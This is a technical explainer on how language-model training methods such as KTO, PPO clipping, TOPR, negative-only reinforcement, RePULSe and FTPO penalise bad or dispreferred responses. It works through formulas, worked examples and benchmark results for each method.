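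Sun trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO alone scored 41.8%. Adding SimNPO raised this to 46.4% and adding NPO raised it to 43.9%, while adding the token-level unlikelihood penalty gave 41.4%. This penalty uses −log(1 − p), unlike the unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper.

These are the best results from a search over settings, and SimNPO had three settings to tune while unlikelihood had only one. SimNPO's lead over NPO is small enough that the search or differences in answer length could explain it. Its lead over plain DPO is more convincing, because the fifth-best SimNPO setting still scored 43.5%.

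Using a greedily decoded response may have put unlikelihood at a disadvantage, because such a response consists largely of high-probability tokens, many of them routine. Before division by the response's length, unlikelihood pushes down a token with p = 0.99 with a strength of 0.99, while SimNPO's push is at most 0.02. This may be why unlikelihood worked best with an overall weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for SimNPO. At that low weight, unlikelihood hardly affected the uncertain tokens at which the answer could have gone differently.

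### KTO: a gate for good-or-bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs and NPO does not use good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues based KTO on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people compare an outcome with a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less to them the further they are from that point.

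KTO compares a response's log-ratio with a reference point z₀:

- good response: loss = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(log r − z₀))]
- bad response: loss = λ_U · σ(β(log r − z₀))

The constants λ_D and λ_U weight the good and bad examples, respectively. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Estimating this properly would require sampling from the policy, so in practice KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt. It then sets z₀ to the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, or to zero if the average is negative. Training treats z₀ as a constant when computing the gradient.

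With u = β(log r − z₀), the gradient for a bad response is

λ_U · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

For a good response, the expression is the same but with λ_D and the opposite sign. The factor σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) peaks at 0.25 when the log-ratio equals z₀ and falls towards zero on both sides. The margin push in Pairwise Cringe has the same shape, because KTO and Pairwise Cringe both use a sigmoid in the loss where DPO and NPO use its logarithm.

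The table compares the four gates on the pair from before, with M_ref = −30, β = 0.1, τ = 10, b = 0 and z₀ = 0. It assumes training has changed only the likelihood of the dispreferred response, so a log-ratio of −20 means M = −10. The gates multiply different quantities, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

| Method | Labels | Gate | Log-ratio −20 | Log-ratio 0 | Log-ratio +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
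| Pairwise Cringe | Pairs | σ((b − M)/τ) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| DPO | Pairs | σ(β(M_ref − M)) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| NPO | Bad only | 2r^β/(1 + r^β) | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| KTO | Good or bad | σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

KTO is the only one of the four whose weight drops when a bad response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference model. This can help when labels are wrong. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to a correct answer while many similar answers have good labels. Training on those answers makes this one more likely too, so KTO gradually stops penalising it. DPO's weight rises towards its maximum on a mislabelled pair in the same position. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, who surveyed work on DPO up to September 2025, also describe DPO as highly sensitive to noisy data.

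The drawback is that correctly labelled examples can also lose weight. If the model picks up a bad habit during training and the log-ratio climbs far above z₀, KTO gives little weight to the examples that could correct it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest lowering β, which widens the peak, and making more passes through the data. A bad response that was already likely under the reference model is less of a problem, because its log-ratio starts at zero and it receives the full weight at first.

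### Does the shape of KTO's gate matter?

Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of the loss at a time. They split each pair in the UltraFeedback preference data into a good and a bad example. They then trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Mistral 7B, for one pass through the data. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks. The AlpacaEval figures are raw win rates.

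| Training | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% | 7.8% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% | 12.5% |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% | 12.1% |
| KTO with log σ, as in DPO | 42.5% | 43.2% | 7.4% |
| KTO with a constant weight | 42.0% | 6.1% | 10.3% |

Replacing σ with log σ keeps the weight high for bad responses with a large log-ratio. This change alone brought KTO down to roughly DPO's level on all three tests, so KTO's lead seems to come mostly from the shape of the gate. The reference point made less difference. However, KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

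The version with a constant weight has nearly the same gradient as the "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper at α = 1. The constant-weight version's reasoning score collapsed, but it beat DPO on AlpacaEval. Removing the gate therefore doesn't always make a model repeat one word, and it can do severe damage that doesn't show up on a test of general instruction-following.

Binary labels also let KTO use imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples when training a LLaMA 7B model, raised λ_D to about 13 to compensate, and still got better results than DPO trained on all the pairs. They generally recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, but suggest putting more weight on the bad ones when the aim is to prevent toxic replies.

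In another test they used KTO to train Mistral 7B on only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 65% for KTO on all the data and 60% for DPO. The gap between KTO and DPO was wider with human judges, who preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's in 73% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62%.

When there are only bad examples, KTO loses its advantage. In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments, it failed to reach a forget quality of 0.05 whether the task was to forget 5% or 10% of the authors. KTO has other uses. For example, *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

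For developers who already have preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better if the labels are consistent and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory. Their analysis of disagreement supports the advice on KTO. With two possible responses and λ_D = λ_U, each KTO step moves probability towards the majority's choice, even when the reference model favours the other response so strongly that a model trained with DPO still gives it the higher probability.

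## How PPO and other reinforcement learning methods penalise bad responses

PPO penalises the policy's own responses when their score, after the KL penalty, falls below the critic's estimate. The difference is called the advantage:

A = score − expected score

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 2.0 on some prompt, and the policy generates two answers that score 3.1 and 1.4. Their advantages A are +1.1 and −0.6. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm in this family, moves the weights in the direction A · ∇log π_θ(y|x). It raises the log-probability of the first answer with a strength of 1.1 and lowers that of the second with a strength of 0.6.

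PPO's critic estimates the expected reward at every token, so one response can contain tokens with positive and negative advantages. GRPO, which has no critic, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions to a maths problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and training penalises none of them.

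Like a dispreferred label, a negative advantage can be a relative judgement. The answer that scored 1.4 may be good, and training penalises it only because the policy usually scores higher. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, point out that with a reward model, the sign of a response's advantage can depend on the other responses in the batch. When a program checks the answers, wrong ones never get a positive advantage.

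For a response with a negative advantage, REINFORCE has the same gradient as gradient ascent, which made the "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper repeat a single word. Sampling from the current policy limits its effect. Suppose a response is one token with probability p and an advantage of −1. Each time the policy samples it, training pushes its logit down with a strength of 1 − p. The policy samples it with probability p, so the average push is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. If the same response were in a fixed dataset, the push at p = 0.01 would be 0.99 every time. On-policy sampling therefore weakens the penalty on responses that are already unlikely, even before PPO adds its own limit.

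### PPO's clipping rule

Generating text is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote them, π_old. PPO measures the gap at each token with a ratio,

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

and maximises the average over all tokens of

min( ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t )

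The clip function sets any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. A common value for ε is 0.2. The sampling model π_old changes with every new batch, unlike the reference model π_ref, which stays fixed.

The table shows an example for a token with an advantage of −1 and ε = 0.2. The last column gives the factor that multiplies the token's ∇log π_θ.

| Ratio ρ | ρ · A | Clipped ρ · A | Minimum | Gradient factor |
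|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum is the clipped value, which is constant, so the gradient is zero and training stops lowering the token's probability. At 1.5, the minimum is the unclipped value, which still depends on the policy, so training keeps lowering the probability, and does so more strongly than at the start. The ratio rises this way when updates for other responses have made a bad token more likely since it was sampled. For a positive advantage, the gradient is zero when the ratio is above 1.2 but not when it is below 0.8.

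Schulman, Wolski and colleagues explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio out of the range, and that taking the minimum makes the objective a pessimistic estimate of the unclipped one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the rule as an approximation that takes little compute to a trust region, which limits how far the policy may move in one update.

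PPO's clipping restricts the penalty much sooner than NPO's weight does. With a clip range of 0.2, PPO stops penalising a token once its probability falls to 0.8 times its starting value. When a bad response's probability has fallen by the same proportion, NPO's weight with β = 0.1 has only dropped from 1 to 0.99. But PPO's limit resets with every new batch, because the ratio of current to starting probability returns to 1. If training cuts a token's probability by a fifth in each of five rounds, the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Clipping therefore slows the fall without limiting its total. It has no effect if the developer takes only one gradient step per batch, since the ratio is then exactly 1.

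### Reusing old responses: Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Training on fresh samples penalises responses the model would give now. A fixed dataset can penalise mistakes the model never makes and miss others that it makes constantly. But fresh samples require the model to keep generating text during training, and that text is soon discarded. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, looked for a way to train for longer on the same responses.

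If REINFORCE trains on old responses, a bad response stays in the dataset however unlikely it becomes, and training keeps pushing its probability down without end. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x), which restores the average update that fresh samples would have given. But this ratio is a product over all the tokens, so it can become enormous. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000, and that one response outweighs the rest of the batch.

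Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) applies the ratio only to bad responses and cuts it off at 1. For a response with reward R, the update is

- if R ≥ 0: R · ∇log π_θ(y|x)
- if R < 0: min(π_θ(y|x)/π_old(y|x), 1) · R · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

Good responses get full weight, as in supervised fine-tuning, even when they have become unlikely under the policy. Importance sampling would give these unlikely responses a small weight, so the policy would take a long time to recover them. For bad responses, Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit only if the weight can fall to zero. With any fixed minimum weight above zero, the penalty eventually becomes gradient ascent again.

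The table compares the weight that several methods put on a bad response as its probability changes. It treats PPO's ratio as covering the whole response, and NPO's reference model as the model that wrote the response.

| Method | Ratio 0.01 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE on old responses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Importance sampling | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
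| TOPR | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.08 |

(Le Roux and colleagues describe PPO's gradient as zero on both sides of its range. For bad responses it vanishes only on the low side.)

The TOPR experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, without a KL penalty. For GSM8K, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems, and each solution received a reward of +1 if its answer was correct and −1 otherwise. Each method then trained on these solutions in a single pass. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the prompt's examples had taught the model to use. PPO stopped improving early. DPO did better but ended well below TOPR. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

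The comparison may be unfair to PPO. The formula in the paper clips the probability ratio for the whole response, whereas PPO for language models usually clips each token's ratio separately. If the experiment followed the formula, the ratio for a 200-token solution would leave the permitted range after the token probabilities changed by an average of about 0.1%, compared with the 20% that token-level clipping allows for each token. Training on that solution would then stop almost at once.

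Le Roux and colleagues also removed the cutoff at 1 while keeping the ratio. In their standard setup this did not reduce accuracy, although the gradients kept growing, because the software capped the size of each update and only about a third of the solutions were wrong. When they raised the cap a hundredfold and made 60% of the solutions wrong, TOPR still improved the model, but training without the cutoff damaged it, raising the share of bad reasoning from 12% before training to 31%. Letting the weight fall towards zero is therefore essential, while the cutoff protects the model under harsher conditions.

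Training on correct solutions alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than training on both correct and incorrect ones. TOPR worked best when correct solutions supplied only 10% to 20% of the total weight, regardless of their share of the data. In a test over several rounds, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept one correct solution and filled the rest of the dataset with incorrect ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when solutions were selected at random.

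Some of the benefit comes from better formatting. Training the same 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 70.9%, but it also cut the share of verdicts that a program could not read from 34.2% to 0.9%. Among readable verdicts, accuracy rose from about 50% to 72%.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar penalty as an optional part of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The penalty applies gradient ascent to failed answers, with a clipped weight for each answer.

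### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues went further and tried training on wrong answers alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, sampling eight solutions to each problem and giving each solution a reward of +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. One version updated the model only on correct solutions and another only on wrong ones. Both kept PPO's clipping but had no KL penalty.

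They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution at all. AIME 2025 and AMC23 contain problems from American mathematics competitions.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC, k = 1 | AMC, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
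| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only by penalising wrong answers raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 percentage points, to within a point of PPO. The pass@256 results suggest this worked because the untrained model could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, so probability taken from wrong solutions could move to correct ones. Training only on correct answers also raised accuracy, but it concentrated probability on a few solutions, and the model could no longer solve some problems it had previously solved within 256 attempts.

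The differences at k = 256 are less certain on the competition sets. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% that the same model scored with thinking switched on. Training on correct answers did not improve accuracy. This is further evidence that the penalty brings out abilities the model already has. The experiments covered only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics.

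Weighted-REINFORCE, in the last row of the table, trains on both correct and incorrect answers but gives correct ones a tenth of the weight of incorrect ones. If half to three quarters of the answers are correct, the correct ones make up 9% to 23% of the total weight, close to the range that Le Roux and colleagues found best. Mu and colleagues, by contrast, had to give their unlikelihood penalty a tiny weight, partly because it strongly penalises routine, high-probability tokens, which REINFORCE barely affects.

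Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not under Weighted-REINFORCE, which includes the small positive weight to prevent this decline. On-policy sampling and clipping delay the damage from a pure penalty but apparently do not prevent it.

### A gate for groups of wrong answers

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines negative-only training for tasks where a program can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a solution that fails a public test is faulty, but one that passes may still contain a bug. Among Qwen3-4B's solutions that passed the public tests, 21% were wrong in CodeContests, a set of programming problems, and 65% were wrong in TACO, another set. Rewarding every solution that passes would therefore reinforce many mistakes.

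NOPO applies the NPO loss only to rejected answers and multiplies it by the share of answers in the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, the penalty on the other 12 has a weight of 0.25. If none pass, the weight is zero. The reasoning is that when every answer fails, there is no evidence that the model can produce a better one, so lowering the probability of those answers may only lead to new failures, which training then penalises in turn.

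Like NOPO, GRPO penalises each failure more when more of the group passes. If a share s of the group passes, each failure gets an advantage of −√(s/(1 − s)), which is zero when nothing passes and grows in magnitude with s. NOPO is therefore close to the part of GRPO that penalises failures, with a reference-model gate added. Xu, He and colleagues found that NOPO beat both the plain NPO loss and training on wrong answers alone. Both of those alternatives weight every group equally, so the comparison supports using a group weight but doesn't show that NOPO's is better than GRPO's.

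These are the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests:

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Average pass@16 over five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics was 52.9% for NOPO, 50.7% for Weighted-REINFORCE, 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% for the untrained model. With Qwen3-8B, NOPO scored 3.9 points higher than GRPO.

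On a single attempt, however, GRPO scored ten points higher than NOPO on CodeContests, and Weighted-REINFORCE scored lower than the untrained model. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO also scored slightly lower than the untrained model at k = 1 (25.3% against 26.0%). Zhu and colleagues found nearly equal pass@1 scores in mathematics, but that result does not hold on these programming tasks. Heavy penalties are much more useful here when someone can try many candidate programs than when the user sees only one answer.

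### Searching for bad outputs that have become rare

On-policy training can only penalise responses that the policy generates during training. Each batch in Zhu and colleagues' experiments contained 8,192 responses, so a harmful response that appears once in a million samples would turn up about once in 120 batches. A chatbot that answers a billion questions would still give that response about a thousand times.

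Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train another language model to find these responses. Their method, RePULSe, starts from a target distribution that exaggerates the policy's bad outputs:

σ(y|x) ∝ π_θ(y|x) · exp(−κ · r(x,y))

A larger constant κ puts more emphasis on low rewards. Suppose the policy gives a harmless answer with reward 1 a probability of 99.9% and a harmful one with reward −1 a probability of 0.1%. With κ = 5, the harmful answer makes up 96% of the target distribution. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so Zhao and colleagues train the additional model, called the proposal, to imitate it. Each training step has four parts:

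1. The proposal writes several responses to a prompt. Each gets a weight according to how likely it is under the target distribution compared with the proposal.
2. An update moves the proposal closer to the target distribution.
3. The policy writes its own responses, which provide an ordinary REINFORCE update.
4. The policy's update combines this with gradient ascent on the proposal's weighted responses, usually at a relative strength of 0.1 to 0.2.

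Zhao and colleagues chose gradient ascent over the unlikelihood loss, which they expected to do worse because its penalty shrinks on improbable tokens and they wanted to make improbable outputs even rarer. They did not test this. The target distribution changes with the policy, so a response that has become much less likely than other bad ones is rarely sampled.

In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with only two tokens, which let Zhao and colleagues calculate the exact total probability of a swear word. This probability fell quickly and then levelled off under PPO and REINFORCE, but kept falling to a much lower level under RePULSe, with almost the same average reward. The reward came from a toxicity classifier and was a poor guide to quality, since typical outputs near the end of training included "member member".

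The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with outputs of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts were a mix of harmful and ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold, and compared the rate of bad outputs with the average return, which is the reward minus a KL penalty. Because RePULSe needs samples from two models, they gave the standard methods twice as many passes through the prompts.

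RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between average return and the probability of bad outputs than PPO, REINFORCE and a version of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared among settings that made bad outputs especially rare. Too strong a penalty lowered the average return. With a KL penalty, once training nears its optimum, making bad outputs rarer inevitably lowers the return somewhat, because the policy with the highest return still gives them a small probability.

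RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues used an automated method to find strings of tokens that provoke harmful answers. It succeeded less often against models trained with RePULSe, though they tested only ten prompts. In both tests, the reward model used for training was also used to classify outputs as bad, so some of the improvement may be specific to that reward model.

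Halving the number of policy updates seriously hurts RePULSe when the policy still has much to learn. RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had twice as many passes when a weaker KL penalty let the policy move further and so take longer to converge. If the starting model is already well trained, it may produce too few bad outputs for the proposal to learn from. A proposal that does learn well is a model trained to give harmful answers, so the developer has to keep it secure.

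## Which tokens of a rejected response to penalise

Most of a rejected response is usually acceptable text. Suppose a user asks how many moons Mars has, and the preference pair is

- preferred: "Mars has 2 moons, Phobos and Deimos."
- rejected: "Mars has 3 moons, Phobos and Deimos."

The only mistake is the "3". A label on the whole response doesn't identify the mistake, so a loss that lowers the response's probability also penalises the correct names of the moons.

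### What cancels in DPO

DPO automatically avoids penalising some of the correct text. It subtracts the rejected response's sum of token log-probabilities from the preferred response's, and both sums begin with the terms for "Mars" and "has". These terms are identical because the tokens and their contexts are the same, so they cancel in the loss and its gradient. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *TAB-PO* that this holds for every token before the first difference between the responses.

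After the first token where the two responses differ, their contexts also differ, so the weight updates for tokens they share no longer cancel exactly. For example, DPO raises the probability of "Phobos" after "Mars has 2 moons," and lowers it after "Mars has 3 moons,". These contexts are so similar that the two updates probably largely offset each other, but this isn't guaranteed. Two responses written independently often differ within the first few words, and after that very little cancels.

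All the tokens after that point have the same coefficient in the loss, but their gradients can differ, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If "3" has a probability of 0.3 and "Phobos" has a probability of 0.95, DPO pushes "3" down 14 times as hard. DPO therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens at first, but a long response contains many routine tokens, and the push on each grows as its probability falls.

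Cancellation also means that if the model gives a correct token in the shared opening a low probability, DPO does nothing directly to raise that probability.

With binary losses, the updates to tokens that appear in both responses don't cancel in this way. Binary Cringe training penalises "Mars" and "has" in the rejected response and raises their probability in the preferred one, but the two losses have different strengths, so training usually still changes the probability of these tokens.

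### When someone knows which tokens are bad

A program can find the bad tokens if the fault has a fixed form, such as a repeated word sequence or a banned phrase. A developer who makes the rejected response by changing one item in a correct answer also knows where the error is.

People can also mark the bad parts of a response. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in a response and explain why (*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*). The model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one from left to right, and each rewrite formed a preference pair with the version before it. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary A/B rankings or on complete rewrites. Each pair differs by a local edit, so the text before the edit is the same in both versions and cancels in the loss.

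An ordinary preference pair doesn't show which words decided the annotator's choice, so a method that treats tokens differently must rely on a guess about which ones mattered.

### Final Token Preference Optimization

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) addresses the stock phrases that language models overuse, which a program can locate exactly. In stories by gemma-3-12b, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text.

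Their first remedy is software that runs during generation. When a banned phrase appears, the software goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and samples again. This removed every banned phrase in their tests but cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on how many phrases were banned. They therefore used the software to collect training data for a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO).

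Each training example ends just before a banned phrase would have begun. For instance, the text might be "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token r is "Elara", and the set C of acceptable alternatives contains "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde", all of which the model assigned reasonably high probability at that position. Training penalises only "Elara", not the rest of the story.

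Using only the first token also helps when that token is part of many words. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token would also block "cat" everywhere else. FTPO trains against "cat" only where the model went on to write "catatonic".

The main part of the loss compares logits. Let Δ_c = s[c] − s[r] be the lead of alternative c over the rejected token. Then

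L_pref = Σ_{c ∈ C} w_c · log(1 + exp(m − Δ_c)) / Σ_{c ∈ C} w_c

where m is the lead that training aims for, 2 by default. With m = 0 and a single alternative, this would be the Cringe loss, which samples its alternative from the model's top predictions. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is 1 when the alternative is level with the rejected token or behind it, and it reaches zero once the alternative leads by m.

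For example, suppose "Elara" has a logit of 6:

| Alternative | Logit | Lead Δ | Weight w | log(1 + exp(2 − Δ)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 5 | −1 | 1 | 3.05 |
| Freya | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| Isolde | 8.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The loss is (3.05 + 0.5 × 1.31)/1.5, or 2.47, and "Isolde" contributes nothing to it. The formula divides by the sum of the weights, so they shift training towards the alternatives furthest behind without weakening it overall. If every alternative led by 1.9, all the weights would be 0.05 and would cancel, leaving a loss of 0.74. Training on the example stops suddenly when the last alternative reaches the margin, much as with RePO's hard cutoff.

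Two more terms hold the logits near their values in the reference model:

L_target = average over C and r of max(|s[j] − s_ref[j]| − τ, 0)²

L_other = average over all other tokens of (s[j] − s_ref[j])²

FTPO lets the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives move by up to τ without penalty (τ was 0.5 in the configuration Paech and colleagues published) and mildly penalises movement beyond that. It penalises any movement in the other logits, with a weight eight times as large (0.4 against 0.05). Unlike the Cringe loss, it therefore limits how far these other logits drift as the shared network weights change.

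Paech and colleagues penalise changes in logits rather than KL divergence for a related reason. When "Elara" loses probability, softmax raises the probabilities of other tokens, even if their logits haven't changed. A KL penalty would respond to these increases and push on unrelated logits, while a penalty on logits is unaffected by them.

### FTPO against DPO

In the main test, Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with their own method on banned lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. They also ran DPO on the same single-token pairs, with β = 0.1. With both methods, they stopped training once the alternatives beat the rejected token in 85% of comparisons.

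The trained models then wrote 1,000 stories from new prompts. "Suppression" is how much less often banned patterns appeared than with the original model. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. "Diversity" is how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set at 100.

| Training | Patterns | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | Diversity |
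|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO suppressed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns, and writing quality never fell by more than 1%. DPO suppressed 81% to 82% and lowered quality more. Paech and colleagues report a loss of 6 to 15 points, although the scores in their table fall by 5 to 13. With the longest list of banned patterns, the two methods were only two points apart on suppression, so they differed mainly in quality. With the shortest list, FTPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9%.

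DPO and FTPO trained on the same tokens, so penalising harmless tokens can't explain the damage DPO does. The cause is probably that DPO keeps pushing after FTPO stops. Two candidates at the same position differ by the same amount in log-probability as in logits, so DPO's loss here depends only on how far the gap between them has moved from the reference model's. Suppose "Elara" starts 6 logits ahead of "Nadia". When "Nadia" leads by 2, the gap has moved by 8, but with β = 0.1 DPO's gate has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. FTPO stops at that point, while DPO continues to push the two logits apart.

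A larger β closes the gate sooner, but in this example β = 1 closes it too soon, with the gate already down to 0.002 when the two names are level. This fits a smaller experiment by Paech and colleagues, who tried four values of β from 0.01 to 1 on a list of 1,000 patterns. At β = 1, DPO lost under 1% in quality but suppressed only 74.7% of the patterns, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. The severe damage in the main comparison therefore depends on the choice of β, but FTPO still had the better trade-off.

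Removing FTPO's safeguards did about as much damage as DPO, or more. In these runs, Paech and colleagues trained until the alternatives won 95% of comparisons. The default settings gave 84.5% suppression and a quality score of 67.9. Raising the margin from 2 to 16, which in effect removes the cutoff, increased suppression to 98.2% but cut quality to 19.6, and the model began repeating single words. Removing L_target cut quality to 39.7, while making it eight times as strong preserved quality but reduced suppression to 55.9%. None of these runs removed L_other, so its contribution is unclear.

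FTPO also had more information than DPO in this comparison, because it used several alternatives per example and DPO used one. All the quality scores come from AI judges, and Paech and colleagues call for human ratings to check them. Results varied on other models. With 1,000 patterns, FTPO achieved 89% suppression on Mistral Small 3.2 without loss of quality. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and suppression was 66%.

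### Weights from gradient alignment: GAW-PO

Many methods for ordinary preference pairs keep the DPO loss and multiply each token's log-ratio by a weight. The response's log-ratio becomes

Σ_t w_t · [log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

and DPO is the case in which every w_t is 1.

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, choose the weights by asking whether penalising a token would undo what the model learns from preferred responses. Before training, they compute the gradient of each rejected token's log-probability with respect to the network's weights. They take its dot product with the gradient for the preferred response in the same pair, and with the average gradient for all preferred responses in the dataset. The larger of the two results is the token's alignment score, a_t. A high score means that raising the token's probability would change the network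 in much the same way as learning the preferred response, so lowering it would do harm. The weight is

w_t = σ(−a_t / max|a|)

where the maximum is over all tokens in the same rejected response. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. In the Mars example, one would hope for a higher weight on "3" than on "Phobos".

The weights can differ only modestly between tokens, because the fraction inside the sigmoid lies between −1 and 1. Each token therefore keeps between 27% and 73% of its DPO penalty, with more harmful tokens keeping more.

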